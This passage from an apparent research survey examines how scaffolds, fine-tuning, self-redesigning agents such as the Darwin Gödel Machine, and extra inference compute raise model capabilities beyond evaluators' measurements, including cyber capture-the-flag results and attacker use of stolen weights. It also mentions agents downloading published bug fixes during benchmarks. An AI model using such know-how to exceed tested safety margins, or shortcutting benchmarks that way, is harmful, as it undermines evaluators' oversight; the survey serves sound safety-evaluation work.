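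Where a paper reported scores at two levels of compute, the survey could estimate the gain directly. In one study, researchers trained a model to check each step of a mathematical solution instead of only the final answer, which raised scores by about 8 points. A larger model with roughly 200 times the compute scored 20 points higher, so the gain from the better checker matched an increase in training compute of about 200^(8/20), or 8 times.

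The survey sorted improvements into five kinds:

| Kind | Example | Compute-equivalent gain | Fine-tuning cost, as a share of training | Inference compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Toolformer | From 1 (no gain) to over 20 | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Prompting | Asking for step-by-step reasoning | Over 9 on many tests | None | 10 times |
| Scaffolding | LATS, an agent that explores many possible actions | Over 10 on a coding test | None | About 80 times |
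| Choosing between solutions | A trained checker picks the best of 100 answers | Over 26 on a mathematics test | About 0.05% | 200 times |
| Data | Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific papers | About 5 in science, over 67 in mathematics | About 10% | Unchanged |

Most of the improvements had gains above 5, and some had gains above 20. In a shorter summary of the work, Davidson and colleagues describe the gains as equivalent to 5 to 20 times more training compute. Their figure of under 1% of the training cost covers only fine-tuning. Some of the improvements with the largest gains also multiplied the compute needed for every answer, as the table shows. A 200-fold increase would add noticeably to the costs of a company with millions of users, but someone who needs a single answer to a dangerous question could easily afford it.

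### Why the numbers are hard to trust

The calculation depends heavily on how much scores on the chosen test improve with training compute. If a tenfold increase had added only two points in the example above, the same seven-point improvement would have been worth 10^3.5, or about 3,200 times the compute, even though the search tool would be no more useful. Something similar probably happened when the developers of Minerva, a model fine-tuned on scientific papers, also had it answer each question many times and submit the most common answer. The survey's formula gave a gain of 6 times the compute on one mathematics test and 1.2 million times on another. Davidson and colleagues called some of these estimates implausibly high.

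Other problems push the figures up. Google had trained its largest PaLM model on too little data for its size, so comparisons with it understate what extra compute can do and overstate the value of step-by-step prompting. Estimates from newer models were much lower. Researchers who invent a technique also tend to report the tests on which it does well. Because gains vary with the model, the multipliers from 2023 may not hold for current models.

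The method often fails for agents. A model that cannot run code or open a web page will score zero on many agent tasks however much compute went into its training, so there is nothing to compare the agent with. Davidson and colleagues could not calculate a gain for most of the scaffolds they examined and suggested comparing agents with one another instead.

### Gains on top of a finished model

METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, made such a comparison in March 2024 to find out how large a safety margin evaluators should add to their results. A model that falls just short of a dangerous capability in testing may gain it later, if its developer improves the model before the next test or someone steals the weights and improves it themselves.

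METR tested three versions of GPT-4 on 195 moderately easy tasks, including programming, server repair, web research and a little cybersecurity. The versions were the raw model after pre-training, the first public release, and the June 2023 update. All three used the same basic scaffold, which let them run commands and Python code. METR then kept the June model fixed and improved the scaffold, adding tools for browsing, editing files and structured reasoning. Finally, it added a second model, trained on 8,947 human ratings, that chose the best of eight possible actions at every step.

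OpenAI's post-training raised the success rate from 5% to 30%. METR's work on the scaffold raised it from 30% to 38%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Each score had an error of six points either way, so the true gain could be from roughly zero to 16 points. Two popular open-source scaffolds, AutoGPT and a version of ReAct, did noticeably worse than METR's basic one with the same model.

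Only the second step is a non-model gain, because standard post-training belongs to the model. This gain can be converted very roughly into compute. METR found that OpenAI's post-training improved performance about as much as the step from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4, and Davidson and colleagues put GPT-4's training compute at about ten times that of GPT-3.5. If a tenfold increase in compute corresponds to 26 points on these tasks, the second step's 8 points correspond to a factor of about two. That is well below most of the survey's figures, perhaps because the survey often measured an improvement against a model that had little or no other help.

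The experiment therefore supports a modest margin when evaluators tested a model after competent fine-tuning, and a large one when they tested it before. METR still expected substantial room for improvement. Its tasks did not focus on dangerous abilities, for which OpenAI may have done less tuning, and it had limited access for fine-tuning. However, METR spent only a day or two on prompting the raw model, which probably exaggerates the effect of post-training.

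Davidson and colleagues recommended a similar margin, which they called a safety buffer. Their example was Anthropic's 2023 policy, which counted a task as passed if the model succeeded 10% of the time. A low pass mark leaves room for later improvements, but choosing it well requires some idea of how large those improvements will be.

### Whether separate gains add up

Five improvements that are each equivalent to a fivefold increase in training compute would together be equivalent to a 3,125-fold increase if their gains multiplied, but might be equivalent to only a fivefold increase if they all fixed the same weakness. Davidson and colleagues suspected diminishing returns, but they found few studies that measured improvements both separately and together.

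One of those they did find, on the coding system AlphaCode, shows how uneven the process can be. Its developers added six techniques, mostly changes to fine-tuning, one at a time to a model with about a billion parameters. The share of problems it solved went from 6.7% to 6.6%, 7.7%, 6.8%, 10.6%, 12.4% and finally 12.2%. Two of the techniques supplied most of the improvement, and three slightly lowered the score. Each technique was measured only on top of the ones before it, so a different order might have given each a different share of the improvement.

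Eli and Joel, two researchers working with the risk-assessment organisation SaferAI, tried to use the survey to forecast how much more capable a model becomes in the years after its developer releases the weights or someone steals them. In a summary on the forum LessWrong, they reported only "very rough estimates" of the rate and concluded that current data was insufficient. They prioritised two experiments, one measuring how well different improvements combine and the other testing the improvements directly on dangerous capabilities instead of inferring danger from average gains.

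The survey took each improvement from a single paper, with its own model and tests, and did not follow any improvement over time. This made it difficult to estimate a rate, which requires repeated measurements with the same model and tasks.

### Thirty-five versions of one scaffold

Coding agents make such measurements possible because some developers release new versions of their scaffolds more than twice a day. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 35 successive releases of Qwen Code, an open-source scaffold, all with the same open-weight model, Qwen3-Next-80B. Each release attempted 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified twice, for 3,500 runs in all. Each task gives the agent a real bug from an open-source project, and the project's own tests are then run on the fix.

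The releases fixed 30.5% of the bugs on average, with no significant trend. The best result, 39%, came from one of the earliest releases, and the worst, 23%, came from one in the middle. The agent's token use rose from about 391,000 per task in the first nine releases to about 668,000 in the latest ones, as the instructions at the start of each task grew longer and the agent went through more rounds of conversation with the model.

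Chance explains part of the variation but probably not all of it. Two attempts at the same task with the same release had different outcomes about 12% of the time, which implies a random error of around 2.5 points in each release's score. The 16-point spread across 35 releases is more than luck would usually produce. Some versions really were better than others, but the developers did not keep the improvements. Releases with more new features also tended to score higher, which suggests that individual additions helped but other changes cancelled out the gains.

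Much of the developers' work was not meant to fix more bugs. One release, for example, added support for other languages in the interface. The developers may also have been adapting the scaffold to newer models than the one in the experiment. Even so, the result fits poorly with the idea that new components steadily raise performance, since thousands of changes over several months left the score unchanged. Adding components can even hurt performance, which *EvoHarnessBench* (2026) is designed to detect. It adds tools, written skills and specialist agents to a scaffold in stages while keeping the tasks the same, so earlier additions may become distractions.

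Qwen Code's best release so far came early, and none of the more than 20 later releases beat it. An attacker could still use that early release.

### AI systems that redesign scaffolds

Human developers chose the changes in Qwen Code. AI systems can now make such changes themselves, test them and build on the ones that work, and this feedback could speed up recombinant growth. A reader commenting on Eli and Joel's post similarly argued that work on a finished model suits rapid self-improvement because nobody has to wait for a new model to train.

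*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) began with a coding agent that had two tools, a command line and a file editor. In each of 80 rounds, the system picked an agent from an archive of earlier versions. That agent examined its own test logs, proposed a new feature and wrote it into its own code, leaving the model's weights unchanged. The system then tested the new version and kept it if it could still edit software. Versions that scored worse than their parents were kept too, because a weak version sometimes led to a much better one later.

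*Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) used Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.6 to write scaffolds. Before writing each new one, it could read the code, scores and complete logs of all the earlier ones. *Evo-Bench* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared nine models as scaffold designers. Each started with the same minimal scaffold and had up to 20 rounds and 48 hours to improve it for another model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The researchers then scored the final version on 448 tasks that the designer had never seen.

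| Search | Starting score | Final score | Cost or time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, SWE-bench Verified | 20.0% | 50.0% | About $22,000 and two weeks |
| Zhang and colleagues, Polyglot (coding in several languages) | 14.2% | 30.7% | Not stated separately |
| Lee and colleagues, olympiad mathematics | 34.1% | 38.8% | A few hours |
| Lee and colleagues, Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line tasks) | 74.7% | 76.4% | A few hours |
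| Huang and colleagues, best designer | 29.7 | 46.3 | Over $500 |

The large gains all began from a very simple scaffold. Human developers already used many of the features that the Darwin Gödel Machine discovered, such as viewing a file a few lines at a time, or making several attempts and having a model pick the best. Its final score was comparable to that of the best open-source agent built by people. Lee and colleagues started from two strong scaffolds on Terminal-Bench 2, and their search added 1.7 percentage points to the better one, or about 1.5 of the 89 tasks.

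Huang and colleagues found the same pattern. The best designer, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored slightly below a set of human-built scaffolds, which scored 47.5 points. About four-fifths of its improvement came from search tasks, for which it had to build the web tools that the starting scaffold lacked. Scores on office work rose by 3.3 points at most. On general tasks, two designers beat the human-built scaffold by 59.4 to 56.3, but this is weak evidence because it comes from a single run on only 64 tasks. The test also favours large gains, because the researchers selected tasks where changing the scaffold changed the score.

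Later systems have higher reported scores. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) lists scores of 56.7% and 78.3% on a set of 60 SWE-bench tasks, compared with 50% for the Darwin Gödel Machine. The systems used different models and partly different tasks, so it is impossible to say how much of the increase came from better search.

### Gains with other models and tasks

A search adds little that others can build on if the scaffold it finds works only with the model and tasks used in the search. Zhang and colleagues tested other models in both their original agent and the finished one. With the finished agent, OpenAI's o3-mini rose from 23% to 33%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 19% to 59.5%. An agent developed on SWE-bench also scored 28.9% on Polyglot, double the original agent's score. An agent developed on Polyglot improved much less on SWE-bench, from 20% to 24.5%.

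Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored no better than its predecessor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in the starting scaffold, but almost ten points higher in the improved one. An evaluator who used only the starting scaffold would have concluded that the new model added nothing, and would have missed a 40-point gain. Compute-equivalent gain would not have helped either, because the better model had not raised the starting score.

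Lee and colleagues found smaller gains that also carried over to new models and data. Their mathematics scaffold, which looks up similar solved problems, improved all five models, four of which were not used in the search. The average gain was 4.7 points over using no examples, but only 1.3 points over a standard method of looking them up. Their scaffold for classifying texts averaged 73.1% on nine new data sets, against 70.2% for the best scaffold designed by people. But on Terminal-Bench 2 they used the same 89 tasks for searching and scoring, so that result does not measure performance on new tasks.

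Huang and colleagues ran a new search for each model instead of moving a finished scaffold from one to another, so their experiment did not test their claim that the scaffolds are transferable. Every search raised the overall score, but in one case the new scaffold cut the score on general tasks from 73.4 to 46.9 while improving the other scores.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, raise a more basic objection. A search for scaffolds attempts the same tasks many times, and an agent given more attempts will solve more tasks whatever its scaffold. They therefore gave automated search and plain repetition the same budget of five attempts per task on Terminal-Bench 2.1. When the methods could use the benchmark's tests to recognise a correct answer, repeating the original scaffold solved 82% of tasks, while the search solved 79%, counting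 a task as solved if any attempt during the search succeeded.

They then searched for a scaffold on one set of tasks and tested it on another. Averaged over three models, the new scaffold solved 63.2% of the unseen tasks, the same share as the old one. Scaffolds may have little room to improve scores on Terminal-Bench. Wang and colleagues suggest that a command line is enough for most of the tasks a model can solve, and *Model or Scaffold?* (2026) found that the choice of model explains far more of the differences in scores than the choice of scaffold on an earlier version of the benchmark.

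The outcome was very different on ARC-AGI-3, a set of visual games whose rules the agent has to work out by playing. Within a budget of 2,000 actions, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 43.3 when it could only refine its play and 77.5 when it could also rewrite its own memory, skills and tools. The same change raised GPT-5.6 Terra's score from 21.1 to 38.2. The agents wrote small programs to compare successive screens and keep track of where they had been. They adapted to one game at a time and did not search for a scaffold that works everywhere. But the games were unfamiliar and gave detailed feedback, which can also be true of software that an agent searches for flaws.

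### Accelerating, steady or levelling off

For one model and one kind of task, the evidence suggests that gains level off. On Evo-Bench, DeepSeek V4 Pro improved the starting scaffold by 9.4 points for less than $1. GLM-5.2 got another 4.4 points for under $40, and GPT-5.6 Sol a further 2.8 for more than $500. These results come from different designers, and the prices exclude the cost of running the tests, but the pattern resembles Jones's model with a thin tail, in which each further improvement requires many times more trials. Several designers also made their best changes early and then damaged them in later rounds.

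Weitzman's limit on how many ideas people can process also fits, because testing ideas for new scaffolds costs much more than generating them. *Group-Evolving Agents* (2026) puts the cost of a full run on SWE-bench with newer models at about $13,000 for both its own method and the Darwin Gödel Machine, and attributes most of this to testing. Huang and colleagues found that two designers kept improving their scaffolds when given twice as much time and twice as many rounds, so the original limits had held them back somewhat.

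The best evidence for acceleration comes from a control experiment with the Darwin Gödel Machine. Progress soon tapered off when the original agent designed every new version, but it continued for longer when improved agents designed their successors. Over 80 rounds, this feedback delayed the levelling off but did not produce a takeoff. In the model of Cortês and colleagues, sudden growth comes after a long period of little growth, whereas searches like this one usually make their largest gains near the start.

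A new base model can restart the gains from better scaffolds. Lee and colleagues believe their method became practical only after coding agents improved around early 2026, and the agent that Zhang and colleagues developed with one Claude model gained even more from the next. Over several years, short bursts of improvement that each level off could look like steady growth. An evaluator who finds that better scaffolds have stopped helping this year's model therefore cannot assume the same of the next one.

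## The same model in different scaffolds

Comparing releases of one scaffold shows whether it is improving, but people usually choose between different scaffolds. In 2026, several research groups compared scaffolds by running the same model in two or more of them. Some found that the scaffold changed the score by 20 or 30 percentage points, while others found that it changed very little except the cost.

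### Comparisons that found large gaps

*The Harness Moves the Score* (Donahue, 2026) collects 64 cases in which a public leaderboard lists the same model on the same benchmark in two different scaffolds. The median gap in score was 15.6 points, and 39% of the gaps were at least 20 points. The largest was for OpenAI's o4-mini at a low-effort setting, which fixed 6% of a set of software bugs in one scaffold and 54% in another. For some leaderboards, Donahue compared each model's best scaffold with its worst, which produces larger gaps than choosing two at random.

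Most of the pairs come from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), where Princeton University researchers test models both in a general-purpose scaffold and in scaffolds meant for particular benchmarks. Gundlach and colleagues analysed the same leaderboard, so their results do not independently confirm Donahue's, but they also looked at cost. In the strongest cases, switching from the general scaffold to a specialist one gave the same accuracy for about a hundredth of the price. They estimate that AI progress cuts the price of a given level of performance about tenfold each year, so such a switch would be worth roughly two years of progress.

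They also found that scaffolds explained more of the variation in scores than models did. They first predicted each score from the benchmark and the price of the run, which accounted for about 52% of the variation. Adding the scaffold's identity then improved the prediction more than adding the model's identity. Holding price constant probably favours the scaffold, because stronger models tend to cost more, so price already reflects part of the difference between models.

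Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, ran a more controlled experiment. GAIA is a set of questions for a general assistant, many of which require web research, reading files and several steps of reasoning. Starace preregistered the study, publishing the hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting the data. Five models attempted 139 questions three times each in three scaffolds. The simplest, ReAct, has the model alternate between reasoning and acting. Another has the same model serve as planner, actor and rater, and the last has it write a full plan before acting.

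The largest gap was 28 points, on the harder of two levels, where Claude Opus 4.7 answered 56% of questions correctly with ReAct and 84% with the planner, actor and rater. These figures leave out runs that failed because the testing software could not read an error code from Anthropic's web-page tool. About 18% of Opus's runs in the better scaffold did not finish, nearly all for this reason, and counting them as wrong answers halves the gap to 14 points. That count is too harsh, since the fault had nothing to do with the scaffold's design. But the fault arose when the tool returned an error, so the excluded runs may have involved harder questions, and the 84% may be somewhat too high.

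Starace reports that the scaffolds had different tools. ReAct had a web browser instead of the search tool the other two had, and it had no text editor. The two scaffolds with identical tools helped Opus by nearly the same amount overall, so the tools could account for much of the gap. Starace also switched off the models' built-in reasoning, which may have made a separate planning step more useful than usual.

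Even with the failed runs counted as wrong, the gaps at the harder level ranged from 6 points for GPT-5.5 to 20 for Claude Haiku 4.5. The models wrote less in the two better scaffolds, averaging around 3,000 tokens and fewer than nine tool calls per attempt at this level, compared with about 4,800 tokens and 22 calls in ReAct.

### Comparisons that found small gaps

In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) tested seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, a minimal scaffold that gives the model only a command line. They also repeated runs with the same model and scaffold, a control that most such comparisons lack. On the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified, changing the scaffold reversed the outcome, from pass to fail or fail to pass, on a median of 13% of tasks. Repeating the run unchanged also reversed 13%, and changing the model reversed 26%.

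They then ran four of the models on 445 easier tasks. In eight of 12 comparisons between two scaffolds, they could use 90% confidence intervals to rule out a difference of more than 5 points. Averaged over the four models, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 points.

Some models were exceptions. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the other two scaffolds, apparently because it did not prompt the model to continue when a response reached the length limit. But with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode solved 27 of the 45 hard tasks in both runs, while mini-SWE-agent solved 21 and then 20.

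Liu and Han also cut off the agents' internet access. In early runs with DeepSeek and Qwen models, agents had downloaded the published fix for the bug in 71% of attempts. If the comparison allowed this, a scaffold could score higher by making answers easier to look up.

*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026), a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, tested two models in three scaffolds on 50 command-line tasks. The gaps between scaffolds ranged from 0 to 8 points, and only the largest was even borderline significant, with a 95% confidence interval from 0 to 18 points. With so few tasks, the experiment could easily have missed a useful improvement. On the eight tasks that involved writing a new program, one scaffold succeeded in 69% of attempts and the other two in 38% each, but each scaffold had only 16 attempts.

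METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared these two commercial products with METR's own simpler scaffolds. It measured each agent's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the agent has a 50% chance of completing. Neither Claude Code with Opus 4.5 nor Codex with GPT-5 did significantly better than METR's scaffolds. When METR resampled the results to estimate uncertainty, Claude Code outperformed METR's scaffolds in 50.7% of samples and Codex did so in 14.5%. METR notes that people normally use both products interactively, whereas its tests involve no user.

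*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) found a similar pattern on 642 coding tasks. For two of its three models, only one of six comparisons between scaffolds showed a significant difference, of 1.7 points. For the third model, Inkling, one scaffold scored 5.8 to 7.5 points below the others.

IBM's Exgentic project tested five models in five agent designs on six benchmarks, without adapting the designs to any benchmark. *The Scaffolding Myth*, a 2026 blog post about agent design, reports that the choice of model explained 28.2% of the variation in performance and the agent design only 0.6%. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* gives a more cautious account, in which the model mattered more overall but the agent design still made an important difference for a given model.

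### The scaffold used for comparison

Chance alone does not explain differences this large. If two identical systems get different outcomes on 13% of 45 tasks, as in Liu and Han's reruns, their total scores will typically differ by 3 or 4 points. Donahue's median gap was about four times as large.

The scaffold that researchers start from is a more important reason. HAL's general-purpose scaffold requires the model to write Python code for every action, even a web search. Donahue compared general scaffolds with specialist ones in 36 pairs, and the specialist scored higher in 34. The median gap was 31 points on a small version of SWE-bench Verified and 27 on GAIA, but only 8 on a web-browsing benchmark where the competing scaffolds had become similar. Liu and Han compared finished products that many programmers already use. Vats and Golev also gave all three of their scaffolds nearly the same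 instructions and written guidance, which removed one of the usual differences between scaffolds.

A poor enough baseline can produce almost any gap in scores. Liu and Han cite work by Zheng and colleagues in which one scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a complete one. Gundlach and colleagues note that the other scaffolds in their own results would have looked far better against a baseline without tools.

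A specialist scaffold can still help when the general one is competent and already has the relevant information. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* compared a general agent with one designed for the ARC-AGI-3 games. The general agent's instructions already explained when to restart a lost game, but the model did not follow them reliably. Moving that decision from the model to a fixed script closed 34 to 60% of the gap between the two agents.

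### Percentages of variance

Several of these studies report the percentage of variance that the scaffold explains. This percentage depends heavily on what else varies in the sample. Suppose one scaffold always scores 10 points higher than another. If three models average 30, 50 and 70 points, the scaffold accounts for about 9% of the variance in their six scores. If the models average 48, 50 and 52 points, it accounts for about 90%. The better scaffold adds the same 10 points in both cases, but the percentage is higher in the second because the models hardly differ.

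Leaderboard results are also hard to interpret because most developers submit a model in only one scaffold. *Model or Scaffold?* attributed 38% of the differences in ability on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard to the scaffold. But 93 of the 111 models appeared in a single scaffold, so the data could not show whether a high score came from the model or the scaffold. Among the 35 entries where models and scaffolds overlapped enough to separate them, the scaffold's share was 14%, though the interval ran from 2 to 39%. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, where more models appeared in several scaffolds, the share was 8%.

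*Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) also used the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard but measured gaps in percentage points. For models that appeared in at least two scaffolds, the median gap between the best and worst scores was 15.6 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet appeared in nine scaffolds and solved between 168 and 317 of the 500 tasks. This range tends to grow with the number of scaffolds, because another entry can widen it but never narrow it. The teams also put in different amounts of effort.

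The model and scaffold explain a much smaller percentage of the variance when researchers treat every attempt at every task as a separate result, because most of the variance then comes from chance and differences in task difficulty. If two scaffolds are equally common and their success rates average 50%, the scaffold's share of the variance is the square of the gap between those rates. A gap of 10 points explains 0.1², or 1%, and a gap of 20 points explains 4%. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* used this method and found that the task explained 32% of the variance, the model 2.7% and the scaffold 0.3%. Such small shares do not show that the choice of model or scaffold is unimportant.

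*Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) reports how the share of responses that count as safe varies with the scaffold. For DeepSeek V3.2, the choice among four scaffolds explained only 2.1% of the variance, yet the best and worst scaffolds differed by 27.7 percentage points on average across the benchmarks, and by 47.5 on one of them. To judge whether a different scaffold could push a model past a danger threshold, an evaluator needs the percentage-point gap on the relevant tasks.

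### Accuracy and cost

Studies that find little effect on accuracy often find a large effect on cost:

| Source | Model | Cost of the dearer scaffold | Difference in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vats and Golev | Qwen 3.6 Plus | 41 times the tokens per solved task | Dearer scaffold 2 points higher, not significant |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, cited by Vats and Golev | Claude Opus 4.5 | 65 times the input tokens | Dearer scaffold 5.7 points lower |
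| Liu and Han | GLM-5.3-Flash | 3 to 4 times the price per attempt | 41 solved attempts out of 90, against 36, not significant |
| *SWE-Bench Pro V2* | Kimi K3 | Twice the tokens per solved task | Not significant |
| Liu and Han | Claude Opus 5.5 | 1.08 times the price per attempt | No clear difference |

The 41-fold difference may be partly due to how tokens were counted. Goose, the cheaper scaffold, was recorded as using only about 750 tokens per step, which is very low for an agent that normally has to send its growing history back to the model each time. Vats and Golev list different ways of counting tokens among the likely causes. Liu and Han calculated costs from separate counts of new input, stored input and output, and found at most a fourfold difference.

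They traced the differences to the instructions sent at every step, the amount of history the scaffold keeps and the number of steps the model takes. Claude Code's standing instructions and tool descriptions take up 16,600 tokens, compared with 800 for mini-SWE-agent. But mini-SWE-agent still used the most tokens with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, because the model took more steps and the scaffold never shortened the history.

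A scaffold can make an agent more capable on a fixed budget without raising its success rate per attempt. If the scaffold cuts the price of an attempt to a tenth, the user can make ten attempts for the same money, which helps if there is a reliable way to recognise a correct result.

### Dividing the credit between model and scaffold

Even with perfect data, the scaffold's share has no single value if the model and the scaffold reinforce each other. Suppose that a weak model and a strong one have these scores:

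| | Alone | With the scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Weak model | 10 | 15 |
| Strong model | 40 | 70 |

The strong model with the scaffold scores 60 points more than the weak model alone. Switching to the strong model adds 30 points by itself, and the scaffold adds 5 by itself. The other 25 points require both changes, so they count toward whichever change is made second. The scaffold therefore accounts for 30 points (50% of the improvement) if it is added second, but only 5 points (8%) if it is added first.

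One compromise is to average the scaffold's contribution over the two orders, which gives 17.5 points, or 29%. Game theorists call this average the Shapley value. It treats both contributions evenly, but it does not predict the result of any change that someone could make.

Which number to use usually depends on the practical question. A developer who has tested the strong model alone and wants to know what a scaffold could add after release needs the 30-point figure. Someone who already has the scaffold and is waiting for a stronger model needs the 55-point figure. The two figures add up to more than 60 because both include the 25 points that require combining the strong model with the scaffold.

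The leaderboard entries that Donahue collected include a real case of this kind. On CORE-Bench Hard, which tests whether agents can reproduce scientific results from their code, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 28.9% in a scaffold called CORE-Agent and 46.7% in Claude Code. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42.2% and 77.8% in the same two scaffolds. Changing both the model and the scaffold therefore raised the score by 48.9 points. The switch to Claude Code accounts for 17.8 of those points (36%) if we change the scaffold first, and 35.6 (73%) if we change the model first. The test has only 45 tasks and each score is from a single snapshot of the leaderboard, so the exact shares are uncertain.

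The size of a scaffold's effect also depends on the unit of measurement. In the invented example, the scaffold adds six times as many points to the strong model's score as to the weak one's. But it multiplies their scores by 1.75 and 1.5 respectively, so in relative terms its effect looks almost the same for both. Converting the scores to compute-equivalent gains would not remove the problem, because that calculation also begins with a particular model.

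### Whether stronger models benefit more

The evidence is mixed on whether better models gain more from scaffolds. If they always did, evaluators could expect the gap between a model's test results and its later performance to widen with each generation. Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold, but among the Claude models, the strongest had the largest gap between scaffolds on the harder questions once the faulty runs were excluded. Donahue found that this gap rose very slightly with a model's general ability. *Beyond the Model* (2026), however, found that on SWE-bench Verified the advantage of complex scaffolds over mini-SWE-agent generally shrank as models improved.

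*Beyond the Model* suggests that complex scaffolds help most when a model is strong enough to use them but cannot yet solve most tasks without them. This could reconcile the findings, because a model that no longer needs help with familiar bug fixes may still need it on harder tests.

For ordinary coding tasks, the interaction between model and scaffold seems fairly small. *Model or Scaffold?* found that the particular pairing accounted for 4 to 5% of the differences in ability where models and scaffolds overlapped. A model's scores in other scaffolds and a scaffold's scores with other models were enough to predict their joint score to within 4 to 7 points on average. Some pairings were less predictable. For example, one company's scaffold gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet its best score, 53%, but GPT-4o scored only 26% in it, compared with 38 to 39% in two others.

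### From ordinary tasks to dangerous ones

Most of these experiments concern programming and web research, but a few have tested cyber capabilities directly, using capture-the-flag challenges, which are security puzzles in which a player proves success by recovering hidden text. In *Towards Cybersecurity SuperIntelligence (CSI)*, Mayoral-Vilches, Balassone and colleagues (2026) ran one model in five scaffolds on 33 such challenges. The model solved 7, 10, 10, 15 or 15 of them depending on the scaffold, a difference of 24 percentage points between the lowest and highest solve rates.

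This range probably overstates the effect for the best models. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues chose a model of medium ability because a leading one would have solved most of the easier challenges in any scaffold. The weakest scaffold also had a strict limit on spending and steps. Most of the researchers work for Alias Robotics, which developed the model, and two of the scaffolds build on their own framework.

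They also found that four of the scaffolds together solved 17 challenges, two more than the best one alone, and concluded that different scaffolds complement each other. However, running four scaffolds means making four attempts, and Wang and colleagues had found that rerunning the same scaffold can work as well as changing it. In Liu and Han's experiment, when a scaffold was the only one to solve a task in the first run, it was usually not the only one to solve it in the second. When the four scaffolds could share their findings as they worked, they solved 19 challenges.

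Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, tested four scaffolds with three Claude models on 17 new challenges from a university contest. As in the invented example, the choice of scaffold made little difference to weaker models, which did badly with all four, but a large difference to stronger ones. With the stronger models, the best scaffolds combined long-term planning with good support for interactive tools, while those with restricted tools stopped making progress early. The strongest combination of model and scaffold would have placed second among the human teams, at a cost of $96.32.

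*CTFusion* (2026) tested two security scaffolds with the same three models in live contests. On average, the scaffolds solved only 7.2% and 5.3% of challenges. This small gap shows little about what the better scaffold could do with a model that solves half the challenges.

Scaffolds for attacking whole networks may become less important as models improve. In autonomous penetration testing, an agent tries to break into a system with its owner's permission. *Cochise* (2026) describes how researchers in this field replaced complex scaffolds with simpler ones as better models became available. It cites earlier work that found a more structured scaffold helped smaller models on tasks involving several computers. Elaborate scaffolds may therefore matter most to people who can only use small models.

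The small average effects on coding tasks are only partly reassuring. Developers have spent years refining coding scaffolds, and the leading products now perform similarly. Scaffolds for less common tasks have been refined less, so the differences between them may be closer to the large gaps on HAL. An attacker can also try several scaffolds and keep the one that works best with the available model. The exceptions in Liu and Han's experiment, such as OpenCode's 14-point lead with one model, are therefore more relevant to safety than the average over their models, in which that lead disappeared.

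Evaluators can test for such exceptions by running a new model in a few very different scaffolds and repeating each run. They need enough tasks to detect the difference that concerns them. Liu and Han calculate that 45 tasks would reveal a 13-point gap only about half the time, whereas 445 tasks would reveal a 5-point gap four times in five. Tests of dangerous capabilities are often expensive and may contain only a few dozen tasks, so they could easily show no significant difference between scaffolds even when the real difference is large enough to put a model over a threshold.

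None of these comparisons covers biological work, where a scaffold might connect a model to specialised design software or laboratory equipment that it would otherwise lack. Adding such a tool is more like giving a model its first tools than switching between two mature coding products, so the small gaps between those products are a poor guide to the effect of adding one.

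## The same model with more computing at the time of use

A user can get better results from the same model and scaffold by paying for more tokens. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, measured this effect in several studies in 2026, mostly on cyber tasks. Its results depend on how many tokens a model may use on each attempt and how it uses them.

### One long attempt or many separate ones

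With serial scaling, the model gets one longer attempt, in which it can explore, notice mistakes and change its approach. With parallel scaling, it makes several independent attempts and someone keeps one that worked.

If each independent attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ, where (1 − *p*)ᵏ is the chance that they all fail. When *p* is 10%, ten attempts give a 65% chance of success and 20 give 88%. Extra attempts only help a user who can tell which one succeeded, which is easy if a program has to pass a test and hard if the answer is medical advice.

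Probability theory gives no such formula for one long attempt, but AISI found a regular pattern in tests with Irregular, a company that evaluates models' cyber abilities. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points. AISI gives the example of a model that solves 5% of tasks with 2 million tokens and might solve 30% with 50 million. If the curve is logarithmic, this model gains about 5.4 points per doubling and 18 per tenfold increase, so its success rate with a budget of *B* tokens is

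5% + 18 points × log₁₀(*B* / 2 million).

Another 25 points would require another 25-fold increase, to 1.25 billion tokens.

An evaluator could also split the same 50 million tokens into 25 separate attempts of 2 million each. If the model has a 5% chance on every task, 25 attempts would solve 72% of the tasks, far more than the single long attempt. If the model instead always solves one task in 20 and never solves the others, 25 attempts would still solve only 5%. The evaluator can't tell from the average success rate at a small budget which case is closer to the truth.

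In *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling*, Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues looked at individual tasks and found that the number of tokens a model needs for a given task varies fairly little between attempts. If a task usually takes about 20 million tokens, ten attempts that stop at 5 million will probably all fail, while one that can continue to 50 million will probably succeed.

This also helps explain the logarithmic curve. Suppose five tasks need 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget then lets the model complete one more task, even though each task has a fairly sharp cut-off. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) derives a similar relationship from a mathematical model that treats reasoning as a random search through skills learned in training.

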